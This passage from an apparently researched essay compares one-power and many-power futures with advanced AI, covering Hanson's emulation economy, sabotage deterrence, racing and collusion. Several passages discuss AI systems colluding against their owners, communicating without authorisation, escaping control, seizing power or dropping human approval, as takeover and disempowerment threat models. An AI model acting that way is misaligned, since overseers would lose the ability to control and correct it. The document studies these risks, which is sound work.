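| What happens to violators | No penalty named | No penalty named | The top agency can defeat them |

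Neither proposal would put anyone above the United States or China. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman praise commercial competition for helping to prevent a concentration of power. An effective limit could make a singleton less likely by stopping any company from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as treaties do in Takahashi's multipolar scenario.

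But a reliable limit would require a body that could shut down data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia even if the American or Chinese government objected. At first, that body would be supreme only over AI development. If AI later became the main source of military and economic power, the body might be able to overrule governments on almost everything else, because it could switch off AI anywhere.

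## The emulation economy

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed account of a multipolar future. Hanson supposes that the first machines able to replace people in most jobs will be brain emulations, or ems, and uses standard economics, physics and sociology to work out how they would live. He presents this world as likely but does not recommend it.

### From one brain to a workforce

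Making an em takes three technologies: cheap and powerful computers, scanners that can record a brain's cells and connections, and models of how each kind of cell processes signals. Early scans destroy the brain. The em has the memories, skills and habits of the original person, and engineers can then train it for a job and copy it a million times.

Hanson assumes that engineers can make only small adjustments to an em's mind, because brains are too complex to redesign. This limit keeps ems recognisably human and stops any one project from improving its ems far beyond everyone else's.

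All the copies of one person form a clan. Employers would want the best workers available, so Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans. In Klein's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson estimates that most ems would be copies of only a few hundred people. Many ems would be "spurs", short-lived copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed.

### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

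Suppose that running a copy of an emulation costs 1 unit a day and its work earns 5. Each new copy then brings in a profit of 4 a day, so people keep making them. The extra workers compete for jobs, which lowers earnings until a copy earns about 1 and making more is no longer profitable.

The number of copies this takes depends on how quickly extra workers lower earnings. If the first million copies earn 5 each, and earnings fall with the square root of the number of copies, the figures are:

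| Copies | Earnings per copy | Profit per copy | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 4 | 4 million |
| 4 million | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6 million |
| 6.25 million | 2 | 1 | 6.25 million |
| 25 million | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single owner of all the scans would stop at 6.25 million copies, where total profit is highest, and keep charging 2. Competing owners would keep adding copies, because each could still gain by doing so. Wages therefore fall to the cost of hardware only if several suppliers compete. A singleton could keep them higher by limiting copying.

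Hanson's own estimate is looser than the example. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and there are 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds. People who need far more than that for food and housing could not live on such a wage, so they would have to retire and live on investments, savings or support from others.

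Economists call low wages of this kind Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, who criticises much of the book in a review for Econlib (2016), accepts this step. He writes that Malthus's model has failed badly for humans for centuries but fits minds that people can copy like software.

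Cheaper computers would lower wages further and increase the population. If the daily cost in the example fell to 0.5, the number of copies would rise to 100 million and their combined wages would rise from 25 million to 50 million. Hanson expects wages to take a larger share of world income than they do now, even though each em is poor. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the share going to owners of capital rises from about 30 percent to nearly 100. The two accounts differ mostly because Hanson counts ems as workers and Bostrom counts them as capital.

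### Growth and the speed of thought

Today an economy that keeps adding machines runs short of people to operate them. In the em economy, a factory that makes computers also makes workers, so labour can grow as fast as everything else. If the amount of hardware doubles, the number of ems can double too, and output roughly doubles. Hanson expects output to double about once a month or faster, with population growth contributing more than new inventions.

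He bases the figure partly on how long today's factories would need to produce their own mass in new equipment, and partly on history. *Introduction*, Hanson's free sample of the book, gives these doubling times for earlier economies:

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 67 times |
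| Ems | About 1 month | 180 times |

Another speed-up as large as either of the two earlier ones would make the industrial economy double every three to twelve weeks, a range that includes a monthly doubling. But two speed-ups are very little evidence, and Hanson describes the pattern as poorly understood. The argument from factories is stronger because it gives a reason for fast growth, though factories also need mines, power stations and building sites, which may be slower to expand.

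Ems could run at anywhere from one-millionth to one million times human speed, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. Hanson's typical em thinks about 1,000 times as fast as a person. It experiences about 83 years in one calendar month, so an economy that doubles every month would seem to its workers to grow more slowly than ours does to us.

Billions and perhaps trillions of ems would live in a few dense cities, where cooling pipes would take up about as much room as computers. Ems would want to be close together because signals take time to travel. Those running at 1,000 times human speed could meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays only if they were within about 15 kilometres of one another.

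### What keeps the em world divided

Several of Hanson's assumptions make a single winner less likely. Ems are hard to redesign, so no project can make its own workers vastly more intelligent in a few days. The economy depends on many firms, clans and cities that specialise and trade. AI not based on brain emulation develops slowly, reaching human level only after the em economy has doubled many times. Hanson thinks such an AI would then be very unlikely to improve explosively in one small place and take over the world.

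Hanson expects the breadth of the transition to depend also on which technology is ready last. If it is computing power, the transition would be broad, because everyone could see ems coming and prepare for them as costs fall. If it is scanning, the transition would be narrower, because the first group with a good scan could run many copies immediately. If it is cell models, the transition would be both narrow and a surprise.

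A narrow transition could be dangerous at the growth rates Hanson expects. If the economy doubles every month, a city with a six-month lead would be 64 times as large as its rival (2^(L/d), where L is the lead and d is the doubling time). Trade and copying could shrink that ratio, but *Introduction* predicts that the gains from this transition will be less equal than those from recent ones, and Hanson expects the first cities that support ems to have an advantage.

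The book also assumes part of the competition that keeps its world multipolar. Hanson usually assumes competitive, lightly regulated markets because they make the scenario simpler to analyse. He considers stronger global government only briefly, as one of several variations. A government could keep wages up by limiting copying, but Hanson thinks this would need strong global coordination and very intrusive surveillance. Without these, a country that allowed copying could outgrow those that did not.

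Even with a thousand clans, the em world could have fewer independent powers than today's world. Clans would supply workers to firms and cities and form shifting coalitions within them, but cities are the most likely to have their own armies and courts, and Hanson expects most ems to live in a few big city-states. He expects big cities to mean fewer small wars but more big ones. He also thinks strong central rulers would be easier to sustain, since leaders could think faster than their subjects and fill positions of trust with copies of themselves.

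### What would end it

Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two. Earlier eras ended after seven to ten doublings. At one doubling a month, ten doublings would take less than a year and make the economy about 1,000 times as large. A typical em would experience a year or two as one or two thousand years.

Hanson told Klein that he did not know what would follow the em era, but he has guessed elsewhere that the next economy might double in hours. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that new ways of calculating and communicating appeared about halfway through each past era and seem to have made the next one possible, as writing and mathematics did for industry. Ems might invent a language for describing brain states, or better markets for pooling what everybody knows. He calls these guesses crude because the pattern comes from only three cases.

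In an emulation economy, Bostrom expects millions of fast emulations to work on AI and very soon produce minds much better than their own. In this second takeoff, even a lead of a few days could give one power a decisive strategic advantage, unless spying and copying had sped up as much as research.

### Bostrom's darker version

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts much of Hanson's economics but is far less cheerful about the results. He compares people to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s as cars and tractors replaced them. Unlike horses, people can own capital and vote for governments that redistribute it. If the economy grew a thousandfold and investments kept pace, someone with $10,000 would end up with $10 million, but someone with nothing would still have nothing. About 30 percent of people in Denmark and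 Sweden reported negative wealth when Bostrom wrote, although many had pension rights that could make them rich.

Even large fortunes could run out if the human population grew faster than its capital. In the worst case, most people would have a tiny income from savings and could not afford the medicines and virtual worlds around them. *Superintelligence 18*, the online reading group's summary of this part of the chapter, calls this unlikely, because people who owned some capital, avoided theft and did not multiply too quickly would do well.

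Bostrom is more worried about the workers. An employer could start each morning with a rested copy and delete it at night, because a fresh copy costs less than letting a tired one sleep. It would hardly matter whether the workers were legally free, because a free worker would spend its whole subsistence wage on hardware that a slave's owner would otherwise have to pay for. Investors could also choose to copy people who like working for nothing.

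Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to exist. They would live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, illness or pain, and would remember having agreed to be copied. Bostrom replies that the owners would choose whatever mood made ems most productive, and nobody knows whether that would be joyful enthusiasm or anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes.

Competition could eventually eliminate conscious minds. Suppose ems find it cheaper to hire a specialised program for arithmetic, then another for conversation and a third for personal decisions. Ems that still do everything themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. The economy might end up with programs more complex than any brain and nobody conscious to enjoy what they produce, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children". He presents this as an extreme possibility and concedes that the parts of a mind may work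 well only together.

Hanson expects ems to lose some inclinations, such as an interest in art or parenthood, but no major human ability. His account conflicts less with Bostrom's than it seems to, because Hanson describes a year or two in which minds are hard to alter, while Bostrom asks what happens afterwards. Caplan doubts that ems would be very human even at the start. He argues on Econlib that employers who can copy anyone will choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with little life outside work. If so, much of Hanson's detail about friendship, love and leisure would be wrong, but the wage argument would still hold.

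### Copies that act as one

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, argued that competition among ems would favour much larger units than Hanson's firms. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Members need not be selfless by temperament, since some might see deletion as no worse than forgetting a day, provided other copies carried on.

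Because its ems are willing to be deleted, a superorganism could save an em at its most alert, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. It could also try thousands of teaching methods on identical students, keep the best student and delete the rest. Suppose a day of computer time costs 1, and these methods let the superorganism do twice as much work on the same hardware. It could then sell a day's work for 0.5, while an em that wanted to go on living would have to charge 1 to cover its computer. In a market where wages barely cover costs, even a much smaller advantage could drive out the more self-interested ems.

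Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first but certain to lose 90 percent of its own population in return. Selfish ems would see that as a 90 percent chance of death, whereas members of a superorganism would see it as ordinary deletion on a large scale. If the survivors could double their numbers every month, they would recover the losses in a little over three months, provided enough factories and power stations remained.

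One superorganism might conquer the rest, or several might unite peacefully. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams of copies from every member of an alliance. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, messages would be short and public, and the team would regularly return to an earlier saved state so it could not carry secrets home. Enough of these agreements could create a singleton. Its members would have good reason to want one, since it could stop the competition that might otherwise gradually destroy everything they valued.

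Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that animals and companies achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, which suggests that keeping values the same gets harder as groups grow. Copies doing different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Constantly returning to a single saved version would therefore slow innovation. Hanson argued that property, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains, because an em can agree, before it is created, to end once it can no longer cover its costs. He thought em organisations would be at most somewhat larger than today's.

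*The Age of Em* concedes some of Shulman's case. Hanson estimates that spurs, copies that willingly accept a short life, cut labour costs by a factor of two or three. But he argues that they can do this without caring about anyone beyond their own clan or employer. That is a good answer for an economy with working courts but a weaker one for war, where no court can enforce a contract between the two sides. Shulman's argument therefore depends more on whether shared goals make armies reliable than on whether they make firms efficient.

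### AI workers that did not come from brains

Hanson guessed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. His guess assumed that human-level intelligence is very hard to understand. Bayesian Investor's 2016 review of *The Age of Em* identified this as one of the book's most uncertain assumptions. The guess now looks wrong. The AI agents that companies sell today came from training neural networks on data, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If ems come later, they will enter a market where AI has already made much mental work cheap.

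The economic argument does not depend on where the copies come from. Shulman made the case for superorganisms in a talk about intelligent software in general, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). Other parts of Hanson's account rely on workers having human minds:

| Part of the analysis | Does it apply to AI that is not based on brains? |
|---|---|
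| Wages fall towards the cost of running a copy | Yes, if several suppliers compete and AI can do the whole job |
| The economy grows as fast as its hardware | Yes, once AI and robots can do nearly all work |
| Copies act as a superorganism | Only if they share stable goals, which training may not produce |
| Workers replace people in nearly every job at once | Less likely, because AI's strengths differ from ours |
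| Nobody can redesign the workers | No, because developers keep training better models |
| Clans, careers, friendship and religion | No, these come from human psychology |

Hanson told Klein that ems would be good at nearly every job because they are so similar to people. Machines very different from us could leave many jobs that people do better, at least for a time. The economist Tyler Cowen goes further and expects that smart machines will always make some human workers more valuable. *Superintelligence 17*, the reading-group summary that quotes him, responds that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see why anyone would pay the person more than the machine costs to run.

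There could be far fewer suppliers than in Hanson's world. A thousand clans would compete for em jobs, but only a handful of companies train the best AI models, and the owner of a closed model decides who may run it. Such a company resembles the single owner in the wage example, who stopped copying early and charged twice the cost. Open-weight models weaken that position. As long as they stay only some months behind, competition can push the price of slightly older abilities close to the cost of computing, and the leaders can charge extra only for what the open models cannot yet do.

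The ease of redesigning AI matters more for polarity. In the em economy, a rival with the same scans and computers has nearly the same workers, and neither side can improve them much. An AI developer, by contrast, can use its current models to help train better ones and keep the results private. The em economy was supposed to double many times before anyone could do that, but developers of trained AI face no such delay.

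## How many powers could keep one another in check

The limits that keep Hanson's ems evenly matched don't apply to trained AI, so something else would have to stop a leader from getting far ahead. Weaker powers might unite against it, rivals might threaten to sabotage its projects, or all the powers might live under shared laws. How well each works depends on how many powers there are.

### Coalitions against the leader

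A leader that could beat any one rival may still lose to several at once. Suppose four powers hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent of the world's resources. The largest could defeat each of the others separately, but the second and third together have 45 percent, and all three smaller powers have 60. If the smaller powers expect the leader to defeat them one by one, they have a good reason to unite first.

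In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps growing until nothing can stop them. Human opponents often ally against an early leader, and long games tend to settle into two blocs of similar strength. Advanced AI systems might be better than past states at forming such alliances, because they could exchange messages instantly and calculate early where the leader's growth would end.

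The weaker powers would still have to act in time. If the leader's resources double every six months and everybody else's double every year, a leader that starts with 40 percent of the total has more than half after seven months. From then on, even a coalition of all the others would be weaker. The United States may already have more than half of all computing power, though no single company does.

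Many scholars of international relations, most famously Kenneth Waltz, have argued that states regularly unite against any power that threatens to dominate them. They based this mainly on modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV and Napoleon. In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth tested the theory on eight cases from other places and earlier times, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, ancient China and the rise of Rome. They report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

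Hegemony, which Kaufman and colleagues define as effective control over another state's foreign policy, is much weaker than a singleton. They class a system as mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. Korea kept its own government under Ming China's supremacy, and Rome never conquered the Parthian Empire. The cases therefore show that balances often fail, but not that one power usually gains control of everything.

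Balances of power often fail because a weaker state benefits when others stop the leader, even if it stays out. Suppose each of three followers gains 30 if the leader is stopped, any two of them can stop it, and each one that takes part loses 10. A follower that stays out while the other two fight gains 30 instead of 20, but if all three stay out, they gain nothing. Some states even join the leader for a share of the spoils. Others misjudge the threat and help a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbour. Qin, the kingdom that unified China in 221 BC, exploited these weaknesses by befriending distant states while it conquered nearby ones.

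Europe stayed divided partly because new powers, especially Russia and the United States, kept joining from outside. That can't happen on a planet where every state is already involved. But new AI developers could similarly help keep power divided if open-weight models let them start only slightly behind the leaders.

*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, draws on a review of four books and concludes that the stronger versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weaker version might be consistent with it if it claims only that states often try to balance against a leading power, not that they usually succeed. AI systems that could make binding promises might succeed more often, because no member of a coalition could leave the fighting to the others. But the leading power could make binding promises too, and might use them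 to buy off the coalition's members one at a time.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could also stop a rival before it gets so far ahead that only a coalition could check it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If a state seemed close to building a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project, first with covert sabotage, then with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with attacks on its data centres. Expecting this, no state would try to gain such dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will behave roughly this way by default, and suggest making the arrangement safer through inspections, agreed steps of escalation and data centres far from cities.

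MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM would stop a project before it was finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM can work only if rivals notice the bid for dominance, are able to stop the project, and convince the other side that they will act.

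States may find it hard to notice a rival's bid for dominance. The main warning sign that Hendrycks proposes is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human help. But AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so there may be no clear moment when the recursion begins. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that a state watching chips and data centres could miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, even though they were watching China's AI industry closely. False alarms are also possible, since a country buying chips for an ordinary cloud service might look as if it were preparing to dominate the world.

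With more powers watching, it is more likely that one of them will notice a real bid for dominance, but also that one will attack by mistake. Suppose each power has a 60 percent chance of detecting a real bid and a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm. With four powers watching independently, the chance that at least one detects a real bid rises to 97 percent, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 34 percent.

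Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

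That example also shows why a threat of sabotage might not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China would risk nuclear retaliation if it launched a damaging cyberattack on American data centres. If vague American threats deter attacks on the power grid, they might also deter attacks on an American superintelligence project.

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and conclude that MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious line that nobody may cross, good visibility, reliable knowledge of who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need to identify an attacker or guarantee retaliation, because it works by disabling a rival's AI project. That answers those two points well, but a state still has to know when to act.

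Even successful sabotage might only delay a project. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developers could restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but it probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped AI development. Delay might still preserve a balance, though, if it slowed the leader more than the followers. A reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that stealing a rival's model serves the same purpose by narrowing the gap between the two sides.

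States could respond by protecting their projects better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore requires states to leave some of their most valuable computers open to attack. Those computers would also be easier targets for criminals, and perhaps for an AI system trying to escape its owners' control.

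*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a different reason to doubt that nuclear-style deterrence would work. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here I is the loss from striking itself, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and D is the damage from retaliation. If I is 1, π is one half and D is 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 to justify a strike. If D rises to 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,002. But in the paper's model of a race to AGI, D has no effect on the decision. A state that waits doesn't make disaster any less likely, because its rival goes ahead anyway. Reliable sabotage could change this by letting a state hold back and stop its rival too.

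In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 percent that deterrence would slow AI development by at least six months. This figure is the product of three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that China will then carry out serious sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is more likely than not.

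### Why racing may defeat itself

States would have less need for sabotage if they didn't want to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions usually used to justify racing are reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

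If both assumptions are true, rivals have a strong reason to attack a project before it succeeds. They might hold off if they didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing. They might not know how close the project was to succeeding, but its data centres would be hard to hide. Or they might expect to win the race themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. A system able to overpower every army could also kill its makers if they lost control of it. The few people in charge of it could also use it to overpower their own government.

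Katzke and Futerman therefore think that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| State A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A's expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 1 + q from racing. A should hold back whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11 percent, so even very imperfect inspections could give it enough confidence to do so.

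The conclusion depends on how much a state values winning alone. If a lone winner gets 9 instead of 2, A needs to be more than 50 percent sure that B will hold back. If a lone winner gets 11, A does better by racing no matter what B does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government confident that it could control superintelligence and survive any attack might well prefer to win alone, unless others could convince it that the dangers of losing control or being attacked are real.

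Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI. Their reasoning is less convincing now that companies sell powerful general models and use them to help develop the next ones. A treaty would have to restrict some of the research and hardware those companies earn their money from.

### Law and markets among many AIs

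Thousands of AI powers, unlike a handful, could not all watch and threaten one another, so they might depend on shared laws, as people do. Law is easier to enforce when no member is very strong. Suppose 1,000 equally powerful AI systems each give 1 percent of their resources to a police force. The police then have about ten times the resources of any one member, and can easily deal with a single member that breaks the law. If there are only four powers, the same contribution gives the police about 4 percent of one member's resources. Each of the four would have to give up a fifth of its resources just to make the police as strong as a single member.

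Even the larger police force could lose to an alliance of 11 members, so it would need support from most of the others. If it became strong enough to defeat any alliance, and also controlled taxes and territory, it would be a singleton. A multipolar world can therefore have police that arrest individual criminals, as long as they can't overrule everybody at once.

Trade would give AI systems another reason to obey the law, since others could refuse to deal with lawbreakers. That threat would not deter a system that could make everything it needed. Good policing would not be enough either if attack became much easier than defence, because one criminal could then do enormous damage before anyone responded.

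Competition could also change who makes up the majority. Suppose 99 percent of AI resources belong to systems that spend some of their income helping people, while the other 1 percent belong to systems that spend everything on growth. If the second group doubles its resources every month and the first grows nine tenths as fast, the second group catches up after about five and a half years. Taxes on the fastest growers could prevent this, but the majority would have to introduce them while it was still strong enough to collect them.

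### Whether AI systems would check one another or collude

Dividing power among AI systems does little good if they cooperate against everyone else. Economists have found that even simple programs can learn to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let learning programs set prices in a simulated market, and the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models also reached high prices, and that small changes to their instructions had a large effect on those prices.

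Collusion normally gets harder as the number of participants grows. Suppose n identical sellers split a monopoly profit equally each month. Any of them can undercut the rest and take the whole profit once, but a price war then leaves every seller with no profit from then on. A seller gains more from colluding only if it values next month's profit at 1 − 1/n of this month's or more. That threshold is 50 percent with two sellers, 90 percent with ten and 99 percent with a hundred.

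A thousand copies of one AI model might collude much more easily than this suggests, because each could expect the others to reason as it does. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), the researcher Eric Drexler argued that collusion would be much harder among systems that differ from one another and can't communicate freely. Only a handful of companies train the leading models, so there may be few systems different enough to check one another. Preventing communication is also difficult. In August 2026, METR found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated without authorisation.

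The pricing experiments are limited evidence about larger conspiracies, because sellers meet every day and can punish a cheat the next time, whereas a group of AI systems seizing power might get only one attempt, and a single member could ruin it by warning people. But the binding promises that would help AI systems unite against a dangerous leader would also help them unite against their owners.

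### Whether one, two or several powers are most stable

Political scientists' disagreement over the best number of great powers comes partly from the word "stable", which can mean either long-lasting or peaceful.

Waltz thought that two great powers would keep each other in check best. Each knows exactly whom to watch, can't leave the task of restraining its rival to anyone else, and loses little if an ally deserts it. But if one gets ahead, no third power is strong enough to restore the balance. The main example is the Cold War, and nuclear weapons, rather than the number of powers, may have kept its two sides from going to war.

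Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that a larger number was safer, partly because a state with several rivals can give each of them less attention and is less likely to get into an arms race with any one. For equally strong powers that divide their attention evenly, the figures are:

| Number of powers | Pairs of rivals | Attention available for each rival | Combined strength of the others against one |
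|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 4 to 1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1% | 99 to 1 |

More powers can form a stronger coalition against an aggressor, but they also create more pairs that might go to war and more states that hope somebody else will fight the aggressor.

William Wohlforth argued for one dominant power. As Monteiro recounts, Waltz expected other great powers to challenge the United States soon after the Cold War, but Wohlforth replied in 1999 that the American lead was too large for any state to challenge for decades. A lead that size can prevent wars over which state should dominate, though the United States still fought in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Scholars disagree about whether Wohlforth's forecast has come true. In 2023, Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks maintained that the world was still unipolar, and the Cato Institute published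 a reply arguing that it no longer was.

Advanced AI could weaken all three arguments. Waltz's balance between two powers requires that either has time to catch up if it falls behind, and a country behind in AI might have only months. Wohlforth's single great power leaves other states independent, but a leader with superintelligence might be able to disarm them. The third argument relies on attention being scarce, which it would hardly be for a government that could assign a thousand copies of an AI system to watch each rival.

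## Whether humanity would be safer with one power or many

A balance among AI powers could last for centuries and still be terrible for the people living under it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence (2014)* describes the choice between one superintelligent system and many as a dilemma. Nobody can predict how multiple systems would interact with one another, so nobody can be confident that they would help people. A single system would have absolute power over humanity, and whoever controlled it would be tempted to abuse that power.

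Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argues that the main danger is that nearly everyone could permanently lose power, whether to one AI system or to many competing ones. To judge the risk, we therefore need to know what the powers want and how competition affects them, as well as how many there are.

### What a single power could prevent

According to Bostrom, a good singleton's main advantage is that it could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races and a race to settle space. Arms races are expensive even if no war follows. If every country halved its armed forces, the balance between them would stay the same and they would all have more money for other things. But a country that did this alone might invite an attack, whereas a singleton could make all countries disarm together.

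Bostrom also worried about evolution, which favours whatever spreads fastest, even if it makes life worse. A singleton could change what it takes to succeed, for example by limiting the copying of digital workers to keep their wages up.

The blogger Scott Alexander took this worry much further in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", named after an ancient god of child sacrifice. In one example, rats live comfortably on an island and make art until their numbers outgrow the food supply. Rats that give up art to search for food then leave more descendants, until none make art. Even if they all preferred the old way of life, any group that returned to it would die out.

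Alexander thinks companies and countries face similar pressure, but spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination have limited the damage. Advanced AI could weaken all of these. AI workers don't need sleep, can multiply until they use up any spare resources, and could leave companies with little reason to please human workers or customers. Alexander's solution is a "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values that is powerful enough to stop destructive competition everywhere.

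Alexander admits that a ruler nobody can threaten might turn out to be another Stalin. In *When "Yang" Goes Wrong* (2024), Carlsmith adds that the argument depends on facts we don't yet know, such as how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to be good. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, argues that niceness can win if people are 95 percent selfish instead of completely selfish.

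The size of the disadvantage matters a great deal. Suppose again that AI systems that care only about growth start with 1 percent of all resources and double them every month. If helping people slows growth by 10 percent, they catch up with the systems that help in about five and a half years. If helping slows growth by only 0.1 percent, catching up takes about 550 years, or more than 6,600 doublings. Growth would have to stop long before then, because fewer than 270 doublings would turn one atom into as many as there are in the observable universe. After that, the faster-growing systems could gain only by taking resources from the others, so the outcome would depend on whether the others could defend themselves.

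### Losing influence without a takeover

People might lose control even if no AI system tried to seize it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies adopting AI managers because companies without them fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow. People don't object much, because goods are cheap and plentiful. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

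Critch tells several versions of this story. In one, AI replaces managers before engineers, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, governments demand more information from the companies, but countries with looser rules grow faster, and the stricter ones have to relax theirs or fall behind. All end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning the result hardly depends on who carries out which step. Shutting down one company wouldn't help, because others would take its place.

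But if the AI managers served their companies' owners, they would spend the profits on what the owners wanted, which would presumably include breathable air. The story seems to require misaligned AI as well as competition. One possible answer is that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might tell its AI manager to stop asking for approval because the delays were costing it business, even if every board wanted all companies to slow down. Each company would then drift further from what its owners wanted. The boards could solve this without a singleton by agreeing to slow down together, though that might break competition law.

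Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar argument to governments and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because both need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and the same could happen to states funded by taxes on AI companies.

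Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. In the absolute case, people struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI systems can pay more for them.

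Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then rely for their income on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption, because people who have lost their jobs can still vote and protest, and they might stop the process while they still have enough influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to resist by using their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. The outcome might depend on whether voters become alarmed before the companies become too powerful to regulate.

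It is less clear that a singleton would help with gradual loss of control, although *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as a risk involving many agents. Competition with other countries is only one of the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for governments to replace people with AI. The others are that AI is more efficient and easier to control, which would appeal to a world government just as much. A world government would also need its citizens no more than rival governments would. A singleton could slow automation to protect people, but only if it already cared about them.

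### What several powers could correct

Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that if it goes bad, all of civilisation goes bad with it. When one country among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can see that other countries do better and may be able to leave, as millions of East Germans did before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. New technology can arrive from abroad, and other states can overtake the country or intervene. People living under a bad singleton would have nowhere to go, although it might still collapse from within.

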